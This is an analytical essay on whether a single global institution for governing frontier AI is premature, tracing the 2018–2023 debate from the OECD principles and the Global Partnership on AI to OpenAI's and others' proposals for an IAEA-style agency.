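# Whether a Single Global Institution for Governing Advanced AI Is Premature, and the Alternatives to It

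## What a single global AI institution would be, and what "premature" means

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models, but their benefits and harms reach people everywhere. No institution has worldwide authority over their development. Scholars, governments and the companies disagree about whether one should exist and whether it is too early to create it.

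Some, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI head Sam Altman, have called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of twenty countries, together with the President of the European Commission, signed a more cautious request, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

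Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". They favour networked governance, in which many linked forums share the work without a central body directing them.

Calling a single global AI institution "premature" is a claim about timing. Evaluating that claim requires knowing what the institution would do and what its founders should wait for before creating it.

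### Centralisation is a matter of degree

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue sits in one global institution. Trade is highly centralised. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules such as most-favoured-nation treatment, which requires a member to treat all other members equally, apply to most of world trade. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear that they would conflict with its rules.

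Environmental protection is closer to the other end. Hundreds of agreements overlap, and the UN Environment Programme cannot overrule any of them when two conflict. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol was promoting gases that the climate treaties were meant to reduce. The conflict lasted almost three decades, until the parties amended the protocol at Kigali.

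A "single global AI institution" would therefore sit near the trade end, and it would not have to cover everything called AI. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could take on a subset of linked issues, such as the most dangerous applications or computing hardware. The common objection that AI in cars, hospitals and weapons is too varied for one regulator may well be right, but it has little force against a body that covers only the most capable models.

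Consolidation means moving tasks now spread over many bodies into one. It is meant to remedy fragmentation, in which several bodies with overlapping membership and no common authority work on the same issue. Scholars of international relations also use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions with none above the rest, which is a more neutral name for much the same thing.

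AI governance is currently divided among many instruments and institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares fifteen of them and cites an inventory of more than a hundred. The fifteen differ even on who may join. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the G7's Hiroshima process admit states that share certain values, while UN bodies admit all states. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, would also admit any sovereign state, and would prioritise development rather than rights and safety.

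Where several bodies compete, a state or company can forum shop, choosing the one whose rules suit it best. Rich countries did this with intellectual property when they resisted developing countries' attempts to handle the subject in the UN's trade and development conference, and pushed it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Weaker parties can do it too. Supporters of a ban on landmines left a slow forum and concluded the Ottawa Treaty outside it, which is one reason Cihon and colleagues do not treat forum shopping as simply a defect.

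### The tasks such a body might have

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models by what each body would do. The table mostly follows their scheme, but it gives testing and incident reporting their own rows because recent proposals rely heavily on both.

| Task | What the body would do | A comparable arrangement |
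|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Establish what experts agree on about capabilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Standards | Write common rules for measuring, building and releasing models | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Testing | Examine models for dangerous abilities | AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks |
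| Incident reporting | Collect and circulate accounts of accidents and misuse | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Check that states or developers keep the rules, and act when they do not | The IAEA's Department of Safeguards |
| Emergency response | Raise the alarm and coordinate governments in a crisis | The World Health Organization's international health emergencies |
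| Sharing access | Bring models, computing power or their benefits to poorer states | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

The review also covers joint research laboratories, which are usually compared to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Most would develop technology themselves and leave other developers alone, but a few proposals would give the laboratory a monopoly on dangerous work, which would make it an enforcer as well.

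People who call for international action on AI seldom ask for every function a global institution could have. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports three more limited requests to the UN Security Council. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common way to define and report AI incidents. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating models and verifying compliance. One agency could do all of this, or several could divide the work.

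Bengio's own panel shows that assessing evidence can be centralised while rule-writing, testing and enforcement stay where they are. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, together with a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel gives all UN members a common body to assess the evidence, but its creation took no powers from the European Union, whose AI Act binds companies in its market, from the national institutes that test models, or from the standards organisations.

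### Premature, undesirable, impossible

Critics of a global AI body make at least three different claims, often in the same breath.

To call the institution premature is to accept that it may be appropriate later. Maas and Villalobos report the argument that an "IPCC for AI" would be premature because the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments, and AI has had nothing comparable. That argument would no longer apply once AI had been through similar assessments.

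Some objections to a single global institution would apply whenever it was created. Cihon and colleagues worry that a central institution offers lobbyists a single target, adapts slowly, and can block better efforts if it survives without being effective. Howard, another critic in the review by Maas and Villalobos, argues that central control over frontier models would favour the laboratories already ahead and criminals willing to steal models, and would have illiberal effects. Better science would not answer Howard's objection, and better inspection might strengthen it by giving the institution more control.

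Another objection is that a single global institution is politically impossible. Drexel and Depp, whom the same review cites, argue that even if IAEA-style oversight of AI worked technically, states would find it prohibitively hard to negotiate. Donald Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, covered in Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), is evidence for that view, but not about whether the institution would do any good. Unlike a design flaw, political impossibility can also end abruptly, after an election or a serious accident.

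The claim that a global AI institution is premature is easy to confuse with other objections to it. Kerry and colleagues join two claims in a single phrase, "premature" and "ill-suited", though only "premature" implies that a later date might be suitable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects several objections to an IAEA for AI. One is that states lack the kind of shared alarm that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. This objection is about timing, because alarm can spread. Another is that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Waiting would not fix this, and the gap will widen if the technology keeps accelerating, so the objection is better read as an argument against slow institutions, whenever they are founded.

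### What would make the time ripe

Writers who call a global body premature do not always say what would change their minds. The following sections therefore use their own test, which has three conditions: enough knowledge to write rules, the consent of the states that matter, and means of verification.

Regulators can know enough to write rules for AI without fully understanding how the models work. Kerry and colleagues quote an international expert panel's finding that developers "still understand little" about how their general-purpose models operate. But medicines regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials measure what the drugs do. The equivalent for AI would be tests that let laboratories in different countries examine the same model and reach roughly the same answer about whether it has a dangerous ability. Experts would also need an agreed definition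 of an incident and reasons for setting a capability threshold at one level rather than another. All of this has to stay valid as new models arrive every few months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a five-phase path to an international agency that starts with this kind of work. Safety institutes first evaluate one generation of frontier models, then build structures for sharing data and testing jointly.

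The states whose consent matters are those that could defeat the rules by staying outside them, which at present means at least the United States and China. A long list of signatories can be misleading if it omits them, as the September 2026 call does, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Consent would count as met when both governments had undertaken, through the same institution, to bind their own developers and to let outsiders check. It has to be the same institution because a government can favour international oversight in general and still refuse the body on offer. China, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), does not oppose oversight within the UN framework, but it has also proposed an organisation of its own.

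States' consent would not count either if it were obtained by removing the substance of the rules. Cihon and colleagues cite the Paris climate agreement as a warning. Negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway.

Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement, using methods that party cannot easily defeat. The IAEA does this through safeguards, its system of declarations, accounting and inspections. Whether anything similar is possible for AI is disputed. Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. His forecast is about politics, but it rests on a technical premise that engineers could in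 principle overturn.

In the fourth phase of the five-phase path, inspectors would compare what companies publish with regulations and independent findings, and would test remote monitoring that uses cryptography. In the fifth, they would audit large data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features on the chips. A design on paper would not satisfy the condition, but a trial at a working data centre would come much closer, provided that a team had tried hard to cheat and failed, and that the developer's trade secrets had stayed secret.

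The three conditions affect one another. Without knowledge there is no rule worth verifying, and a government may withhold consent mainly because it cannot tell whether its rival would comply. The tasks in the table also differ in which conditions they need. Only monitoring and enforcement need all three in full. A scientific panel needs no inspectors, and its purpose is to supply the knowledge that others lack. Incident reporting needs a shared definition and modest goodwill.

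### The cost of waiting

Delay also has drawbacks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), produced by the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, argues for a UN-centred system and for accepted frameworks and standards "at the earliest opportunity". It supports this by citing a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports and so rises with press attention as well as with harm.

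The time it takes to set up an institution is a stronger reason to start early. Cihon and colleagues note that governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took ninety-one months. If an AI institution moved at Kyoto's pace, and governments began work only once all three conditions visibly held, it would start operating about a decade after the time they had judged right. In the meantime, the leading companies and states would set their own practices, and later negotiators would have to start from those.

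Altman raised a similar worry at the Security Council, that AI moves "so fast that people can no longer follow" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). By November 2026, Guterres was asking for safeguards within twelve months, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A treaty that took as long as Kyoto could not meet that deadline.

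Founding an institution too early can also do harm. Cihon and colleagues fear that the public failure of a flagship AI institution would discredit better proposals after it, and that a bad design, once locked in, could be worse than fragmentation. They also mention ways to make the choice less stark, including expiry dates, periodic renegotiation and a modular structure to which members add functions over time. With these, governments could open an institution for the tasks whose conditions were already met and add inspection once someone had shown that it worked.

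## The first debate over centralising AI governance, 2018–2022

In 2018 governments had not agreed on any common standard for AI. Over the next four years they adopted two sets of non-binding principles and founded one small organisation, which struggled. Scholars proposed several kinds of central body, and Cihon and colleagues used the history of other international agreements to assess whether centralising was a good idea. Nearly all of this happened while only a few governments paid much attention to AI, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

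### Two sets of principles

The earlier set came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles. AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust, secure and safe. Those who build or operate it should be accountable for how it works. The document also makes five recommendations to governments, such as to invest in research and to develop indicators that allow comparison between countries. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment by governments to do their best to follow it, and is not legally binding.

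The OECD produced its recommendation on AI quickly. In May 2018 one of its committees decided to convene a group of experts. More than fifty people from governments, companies, trade unions and universities met four times, and ministers adopted the recommendation in May 2019. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it. By May 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024).

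Agreement came easily partly because the recommendation left the hard questions open. Under its safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, but the recommendation gives officials no help in deciding whether a particular system does.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a far wider membership. In November 2019 its General Conference gave UNESCO two years to draft global standards on the ethics of AI, and in 2021 it adopted a recommendation. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and had not rejoined by then.

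### An international panel becomes the Global Partnership on AI

On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that their countries would seek to create an International Panel on AI. They had the IPCC in mind. Under the mandate Trudeau published that December, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, look for gaps in existing work and help governments to coordinate. A draft plan, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), added an independent secretariat, a steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society groups, and a yearly meeting of experts. Participating countries would promise only to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

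The United States still refused to back the panel, which every other G7 member supported at the Biarritz summit in 2019. France's digital minister, Cédric O, told WIRED a few months later that "there is a common consensus but for one country". The US government worried that the project might slow American technology companies.

The United States joined in 2020 after all. Two of its reasons, according to Andrew Wyckoff in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), were to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration also disliked any association with the IPCC and climate change, so the panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). It began work with fifteen founding members and, with American support, a secretariat hosted by the OECD. This was a poor start as a test of consent, because the agreement of the United States and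 China matters most, and the United States had joined partly to keep China at a distance.

GPAI's later troubles were mostly administrative. Canada and France had wanted to lead the institution, and they set up one centre in Montreal and another in Paris to run the working groups. Other members saw the two founders as being in control and had little reason to treat GPAI as their own. The arrangement also made it hard to raise money, because governments can rarely pay for another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went, and the early momentum faded. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

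Members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Its experts expected to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that officials with formal mandates should handle policy at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD defined AI, developed a scheme for classifying AI systems and worked on defining and tracking incidents. In July 2024 its Secretary-General announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's AI work. The combined body kept GPAI's name, covered 44 countries and could draw on OECD members' regular dues.

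Wyckoff concludes that the UN should use an existing organisation with a proven record rather than build a new one. He also belongs to the Kerry and colleagues group, who call consolidation premature, but GPAI's record is weaker evidence for that view than it may seem. Control by two hosts, an unreliable budget and a disputed mandate are design faults that founders could avoid or repeat in any year. The two years in which the United States stayed out are better evidence about timing, since they show that governments may refuse to join even a body with no power over anyone. GPAI's record doesn't show how a regulator would have fared, because its job never included writing rules or inspecting companies.

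GPAI's clear success was in expanding its membership, which rose from 15 to 29 in four years, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the new members. The low cost of joining probably contributed to this growth, but it also left GPAI short of money.

### Early designs for a central body

Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, had already called for one body to cover every application of AI. The more detailed proposals that followed were more cautious.

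Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018 and revised the idea in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which starts from the difference between hard and soft law. Law is hard when its rules are precise and binding and a third party has authority to interpret and enforce them. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Hard law makes promises more credible, while soft law is quicker to agree on, easier to change and less of a threat to sovereignty.

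They argued that AI would probably need hard law eventually, but soft law first. States would be tempted to cheat because AI shifts the balance of power between countries, and cheating would be hard to detect because weaker states lack the expertise to keep up with the technology. Both are reasons for binding rules and a strong central authority. But in 2020 nobody could foresee which problems would need rules, states were likely to guard information of military value, and there was no consensus to build on. They therefore proposed that the organisation begin informally, in a neutral country, with non-binding recommendations and standards. It might become more formal later, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) did when it turned into the WTO.

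Erdélyi and Goldsmith were two of the first people to propose a strong central body for AI governance, but by 2020 they no longer insisted on a new organisation. The OECD had opened an AI policy observatory, UNESCO was drafting its recommendation, GPAI was being set up, and a roundtable in Dubai offered a venue outside the West. They thought that if one of these could become the lead agency, adding another body would be counterproductive. They also called the prospect of a formal agency with regulatory powers "rather remote at the moment", an early version of the view that such an agency is premature.

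Others looked to the UN. *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, 2019), a submission to a panel that the Secretary-General had set up, called for a dedicated and well-funded AI regime, perhaps a specialised agency like the World Health Organization. It suggested three components: a coordinator to pull together existing law and prompt new treaties, an intergovernmental panel to measure and forecast progress in AI, and a research organisation to build AI in the public interest. Representatives of non-state groups would also vote, as they do in the International Labour Organization (ILO).

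Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach (2020), in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a permanent G20 committee that would convene heads of government. It would link existing organisations, watch for coming risks and consult the public, including people in countries outside the G20. It would also study how existing rules fit together and where they conflict, but would issue none of its own. They considered giving it direct enforcement powers "neither feasible nor desirable". They feared that even this committee might ask too much of G20 governments, so they also proposed, as a first step, a voluntary discussion forum that would require no reform of the G20.

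"Central" meant something fairly modest in these years. None of these three proposals gave its body inspectors or enforcement powers at the outset, so the objection that states would never accept an IAEA for AI applies poorly to them.

### Power and cost

Cihon and two colleagues had signed the submission to the UN, but a year later they were agnostic about centralisation in their conference paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (February 2020). Their subsequent journal article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), also applies the argument to "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The three weigh six considerations, of which two favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on how the institution works.

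One argument for centralising AI governance is that a central institution could have more political power. The main evidence is the contrast between the WTO's authority over trade and the weakness of the central institution for environmental governance. Cihon and colleagues also cite the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum that discusses problems common to many internet bodies but has no mandate even to consolidate their principles. A central AI institution with real authority could forecast new capabilities and get other organisations to prepare for them.

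The WTO example applies only partly to AI. The WTO and the other large economic institutions had the express support of the United States, and the paper concedes that they may simply have formalised state power. The WTO still depends on that support. In December 2019 its appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. A central AI body would also depend on the United States, which had just turned down a more modest proposal for a panel.

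The other argument for centralisation is efficiency, which also affects who can take part. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion. Each agreement has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and countries with small budgets struggle to keep up. The parallel with AI is a good one because the expense depends much more on the number of forums than on their subject. Cihon and colleagues already saw several AI organisations each paying for the same scarce machine learning specialists. They also saw meetings held simultaneously in distant places, which strained the budgets of civil society groups. If companies can attend and their critics cannot, the companies' influence grows. A single body would reduce these costs, but only for those it admits, and GPAI's members found that joining did not guarantee much influence.

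### Slow, brittle and shallow

The paper's main evidence that central institutions are slow to build is how long governments took to complete the Kyoto Protocol and successive tariff rounds. It also cites the legal scholar Colin Picker, who found that central regimes for new technologies are hard to agree on when a few states have much more at stake than the rest or when some parties know much more than others, and both conditions apply to AI.

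Picker's conditions are better evidence than the tariff figures. The later trade round took longer partly because its parties were negotiating deeper cuts (38 per cent, compared with 26), and an agreement on frontier AI might need only a few states at first. The content of an agreement matters too. The OECD's members agreed on their principles within a year, but the principles were not binding.

A central institution may also be brittle, or unable to adapt when circumstances change. The ILO, for example, had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. Governing advanced AI would probably require more adaptation than governing labour does, since a new kind of model could create risks outside the institution's original mandate.

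Corporate capture is a related danger of centralisation. Cihon and colleagues point to accusations that companies had undue influence over the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But a fragmented system also favours powerful actors, because only they can afford to send people to every forum.

The paper also argues that having many bodies is safer than having one, because a system of many bodies fails in the same way only if all of them break or stop adapting at once. But such a system can also fail while every body works as intended, if none of them has authority over the companies that build frontier models.

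The other argument against centralising is that strict rules keep states out, while wide membership tends to weaken the rules. Cihon and colleagues write that a central AI body "will likely need to restrict membership to have teeth". They cite the Paris climate agreement as a case where rules were weakened to widen membership. As an alternative, they point to the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a US-led group that obtained commitments from countries the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. States could similarly cover military AI with separate treaties on testing, liability and use, so that the major powers might ratify at least some of them.

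This historical parallel fits frontier AI best, because the states that lead in AI had already resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. The Asia-Pacific case is weaker than it appears, because the partnership's commitments were not binding. Like the Paris Agreement, it gained participation by giving up strictness. The trade and ozone regimes, also discussed in the paper, are a more hopeful precedent. They gained members and tightened their rules over time, which suggests that the trade-off between participation and strictness is worst at the founding and that an institution that starts weak can become stronger.

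### Forum shopping and coordination

The United States has led most of the successful attempts at forum shopping, or moving an issue to a more favourable forum. In AI, the threat of forum shopping came from campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. Frustrated by slow talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they spoke of leaving for a new forum, as the campaign against landmines had done. Leading AI companies sent representatives to the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

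Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping would help or harm. The landmine precedent is discouraging for frontier AI. The Ottawa Treaty could do a lot of good without the United States, Russia and China, none of which joined, because many other countries had mines to clear and stockpiles to destroy. A treaty on frontier models without the United States and China would cover very few of the models.

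A central institution can also keep policies consistent, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one. Several organisations have worked to cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often at the request of the parties to the UN climate convention. Separate arrangements can also lead to a central institution, as when the WTO grew out of GATT and many regional, bilateral and sectoral trade agreements. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, in which many centres act independently, add that it lets governments try different policies and learn from the results.

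This may not work as well for AI. The trade agreements took decades to coalesce, including years of forum shopping and inaction, and there is unlikely to be that much time with AI. AI's problems are also closely connected, because rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of it. Separate bodies for AI in cars and AI in weapons would soon have to take account of each other. Finally, relying on competition between institutions to settle who does what assumes something like an open market, but a few great powers can decide which forums matter, and a few suppliers control most of the computing power.

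### Two conclusions and a missing threshold

Cihon and colleagues conclude that much depends on how a central institution is designed. An adaptable one with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but they fear that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation, partly because early designs can last a long time. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, copied its targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had drawn them from a treaty on air pollution, and most countries still frame their pledges under the Paris agreement in the same way. They also warn that centralising may solve the wrong problem. If rivalry between states prevents agreement, a new institution adds complexity, uses up scarce political attention and draws talks away from experienced bodies.

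Their other conclusion is that fragmentation would persist for the time being, and that someone should watch how it developed. They propose three questions:

- **Conflict:** do the principles and rules of different bodies contradict one another?
- **Coordination:** do the bodies take steps to work together, and do their rules reinforce each other?
- **Catalyst:** does the system fill gaps in governance on its own initiative?

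Surveys of experts and officials would supply some of the answers. Researchers could also map which institutions cite each other, and use software to search their documents for contradictions. The OECD's observatory, or the board of heads of UN organisations, could review the results regularly.

Failure would show up as contradictory rules, bodies that ignore each other, and problems that nobody takes on. Cihon and colleagues name high-level machine intelligence and cyberwarfare that uses AI as examples of problems that international law doesn't clearly cover. In 2020, they already saw growing failures on autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare.

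The list is sensible, but the paper does not specify how much conflict would be too much, or how long a gap could stay open before governments should give up on the existing bodies. Anyone who prefers to wait can therefore always ask for more monitoring. The OECD is also an awkward choice of monitor, since it would be judging a system in which it was a leading member.

The paper's six considerations rest on roughly a dozen historical episodes, which it uses as illustrations and did not sample by any rule. Trade by itself serves as evidence that central institutions are powerful, take a long time to negotiate, and can emerge without a plan. Such cases can show that an effect is possible, but not how often central bodies turn brittle or whether the savings from a single secretariat outweigh the risk of capture. The conference paper's summary of its cases also includes no institution whose main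 work is inspection, so it offers little guidance on the most demanding task a global AI body might have.

### The three conditions at the end of 2022

None of the three conditions for an institution that could enforce rules on advanced AI held at the end of 2022. Knowledge was so limited that the OECD had to revise its definition of an AI system in November 2023, in part to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. Consent was also lacking, since the United States had taken two years to accept GPAI and China was not a member. Both countries had welcomed principles through the G20, but these contained no commitments that an outsider could check.

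Verification received the least attention. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected violations to be hard to detect, but did not describe what an inspector would examine. Cihon and colleagues mentioned that a central body might govern large computing resources, but did not develop the idea. Such resources are physical, so an inspector could find and count them.

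## The 2023 proposals for an international AI agency

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In May 2023, dozens of leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By that summer, OpenAI's head was among those calling for an international institution, and Britain was planning a summit on AI safety. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, told the Council's first debate on AI that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while printed books had taken more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe.

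Most of the earlier designs had covered AI in general. The main proposals of 2023 concentrated on the most capable models, and some of their authors worked for the companies that made those models. These authors knew the technology well, but their employers had an interest in the outcome.

### OpenAI's inspectorate for superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a short post by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such systems.

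The agency would inspect AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely they deployed a system and set how secure it had to be. Its authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The post gives no figure for either, and Quartz noted at the time that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold. The choice of threshold matters because a regulator can measure computing power before training begins, but can test capability only once a model exists.

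OpenAI's founders said that the systems of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to build models well below the threshold without licences or audits. So OpenAI was proposing a strict regulator that would not yet regulate anything OpenAI sold. That is a good reason for suspicion, but a high threshold also has practical advantages. An agency that monitors a handful of projects needs far fewer inspectors and has less reason to interfere in matters that states want to keep for themselves. Under the proposal, the agency would deal only with existential risk and leave states to decide matters such as what an AI should be allowed to say.

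A less noticed part of the post goes beyond inspection and suggests that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that developers could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. An annual limit would require a measure of capability that rival companies and states all accepted, and no such measure existed.

The founders expected the agency to come last, after companies had voluntarily adopted some of its likely requirements and individual countries had then imposed them. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making international inspection workable, but they did not explain how inspectors would track either.

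### What Guterres endorsed

Asked about AI at a UN press briefing on 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's post, Guterres said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked the IAEA because it was a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, even if limited. He added that only member states could create such an agency.

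At the same briefing, Guterres said that in areas that move this fast, norms set today would "probably be outdated tomorrow", which is a reason to doubt that an international AI agency could do much regulating. He thought treaties could set a few red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, but otherwise preferred codes of conduct that governments, companies and others would keep revising.

Guterres was more formal but no more specific in his speech to the Security Council on 18 July. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity inspired by "such models as" the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the IPCC. These bodies do very different work. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, ICAO audits aviation regulators and the IPCC assesses climate research. Guterres wanted the new entity to administer any monitoring that states agreed on and to lend expertise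 to governments that lacked it. He also warned that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders "leaving very little trace".

Guterres endorsed an agency in principle without choosing a design. He could appoint advisers on his own authority, and he announced a board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

### Four institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first identified eight functions that needed to be carried out, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and then grouped them into four possible institutions. Its eleven authors, including Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper left open whether the institutions should be new, and did not claim that its grouping was the best one.

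A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Its precedents are the IPCC, the similar panel on biodiversity, and the scientists who assess ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The main difficulty was that the commission would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on, whereas a recent IPCC report had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Politics could also distort the work, especially if states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but suspected that smaller, less official panels might keep up with the technology better.

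An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards for advanced models, help countries adopt them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Monitoring could range from asking states to report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to auditing national regulators or, most intrusively, detecting and inspecting large data centres.

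Ho and colleagues acknowledge more problems with the Governance Organization than with their other proposals. International standards take a long time to write, but a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later. This rapid change also makes it hard to decide which models the rules should cover. States need a reason to join, and Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI or computing power, or restricting imports from countries that stay out. If the agreement came to resemble arms control, states would worry that others were secretly cheating and that inspectors would pass their secrets to rivals. Negotiations over verification were difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.

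A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy, commission or build advanced AI for societies that commercial developers serve badly. Gavi does something similar when it funds innovation and negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. Ho and colleagues also cite the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, which governments discussed after the Second World War but never created. More speculatively, the Collaborative could reward states that accept safety rules with access to its models. But a model may be of little use to a country without the trained people, infrastructure and local firms to apply it. And if the most useful models are general-purpose, distributing them also spreads any dangerous abilities they have.

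The **AI Safety Project** would resemble CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would give leading researchers the computing power, engineers and access to models to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. One risk raised in the proposal is that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed. Companies might also refuse access, since visiting researchers could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Some research can avoid this problem, because researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities with the kind of access customers have, and those who study a model's internal workings may not need the newest model. The Project is unusual in depending more on the consent of companies than on that of states.

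### Where the proposals stood among the others

Maas and Villalobos were compiling a review, *International AI Institutions*, in the same months. It sorts institutions into seven models. Ho and colleagues' four bodies fall under five of them, because the Governance Organization counts as both policy coordination and enforcement. The other two models are forums for political agreement and bodies for emergencies. Marcus and Reuel's International Agency for AI is classed as a forum despite its name, since its job would be to convene experts and develop tools. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed an emergency body, the Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators and could block uploads of highly dangerous open-source models.

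OpenAI's proposed agency belongs to the enforcement category, where proposals were especially common. Some others were much stricter. PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted an agency to approve every large training run in advance. Miotti proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with a ban on building comparable systems anywhere else.

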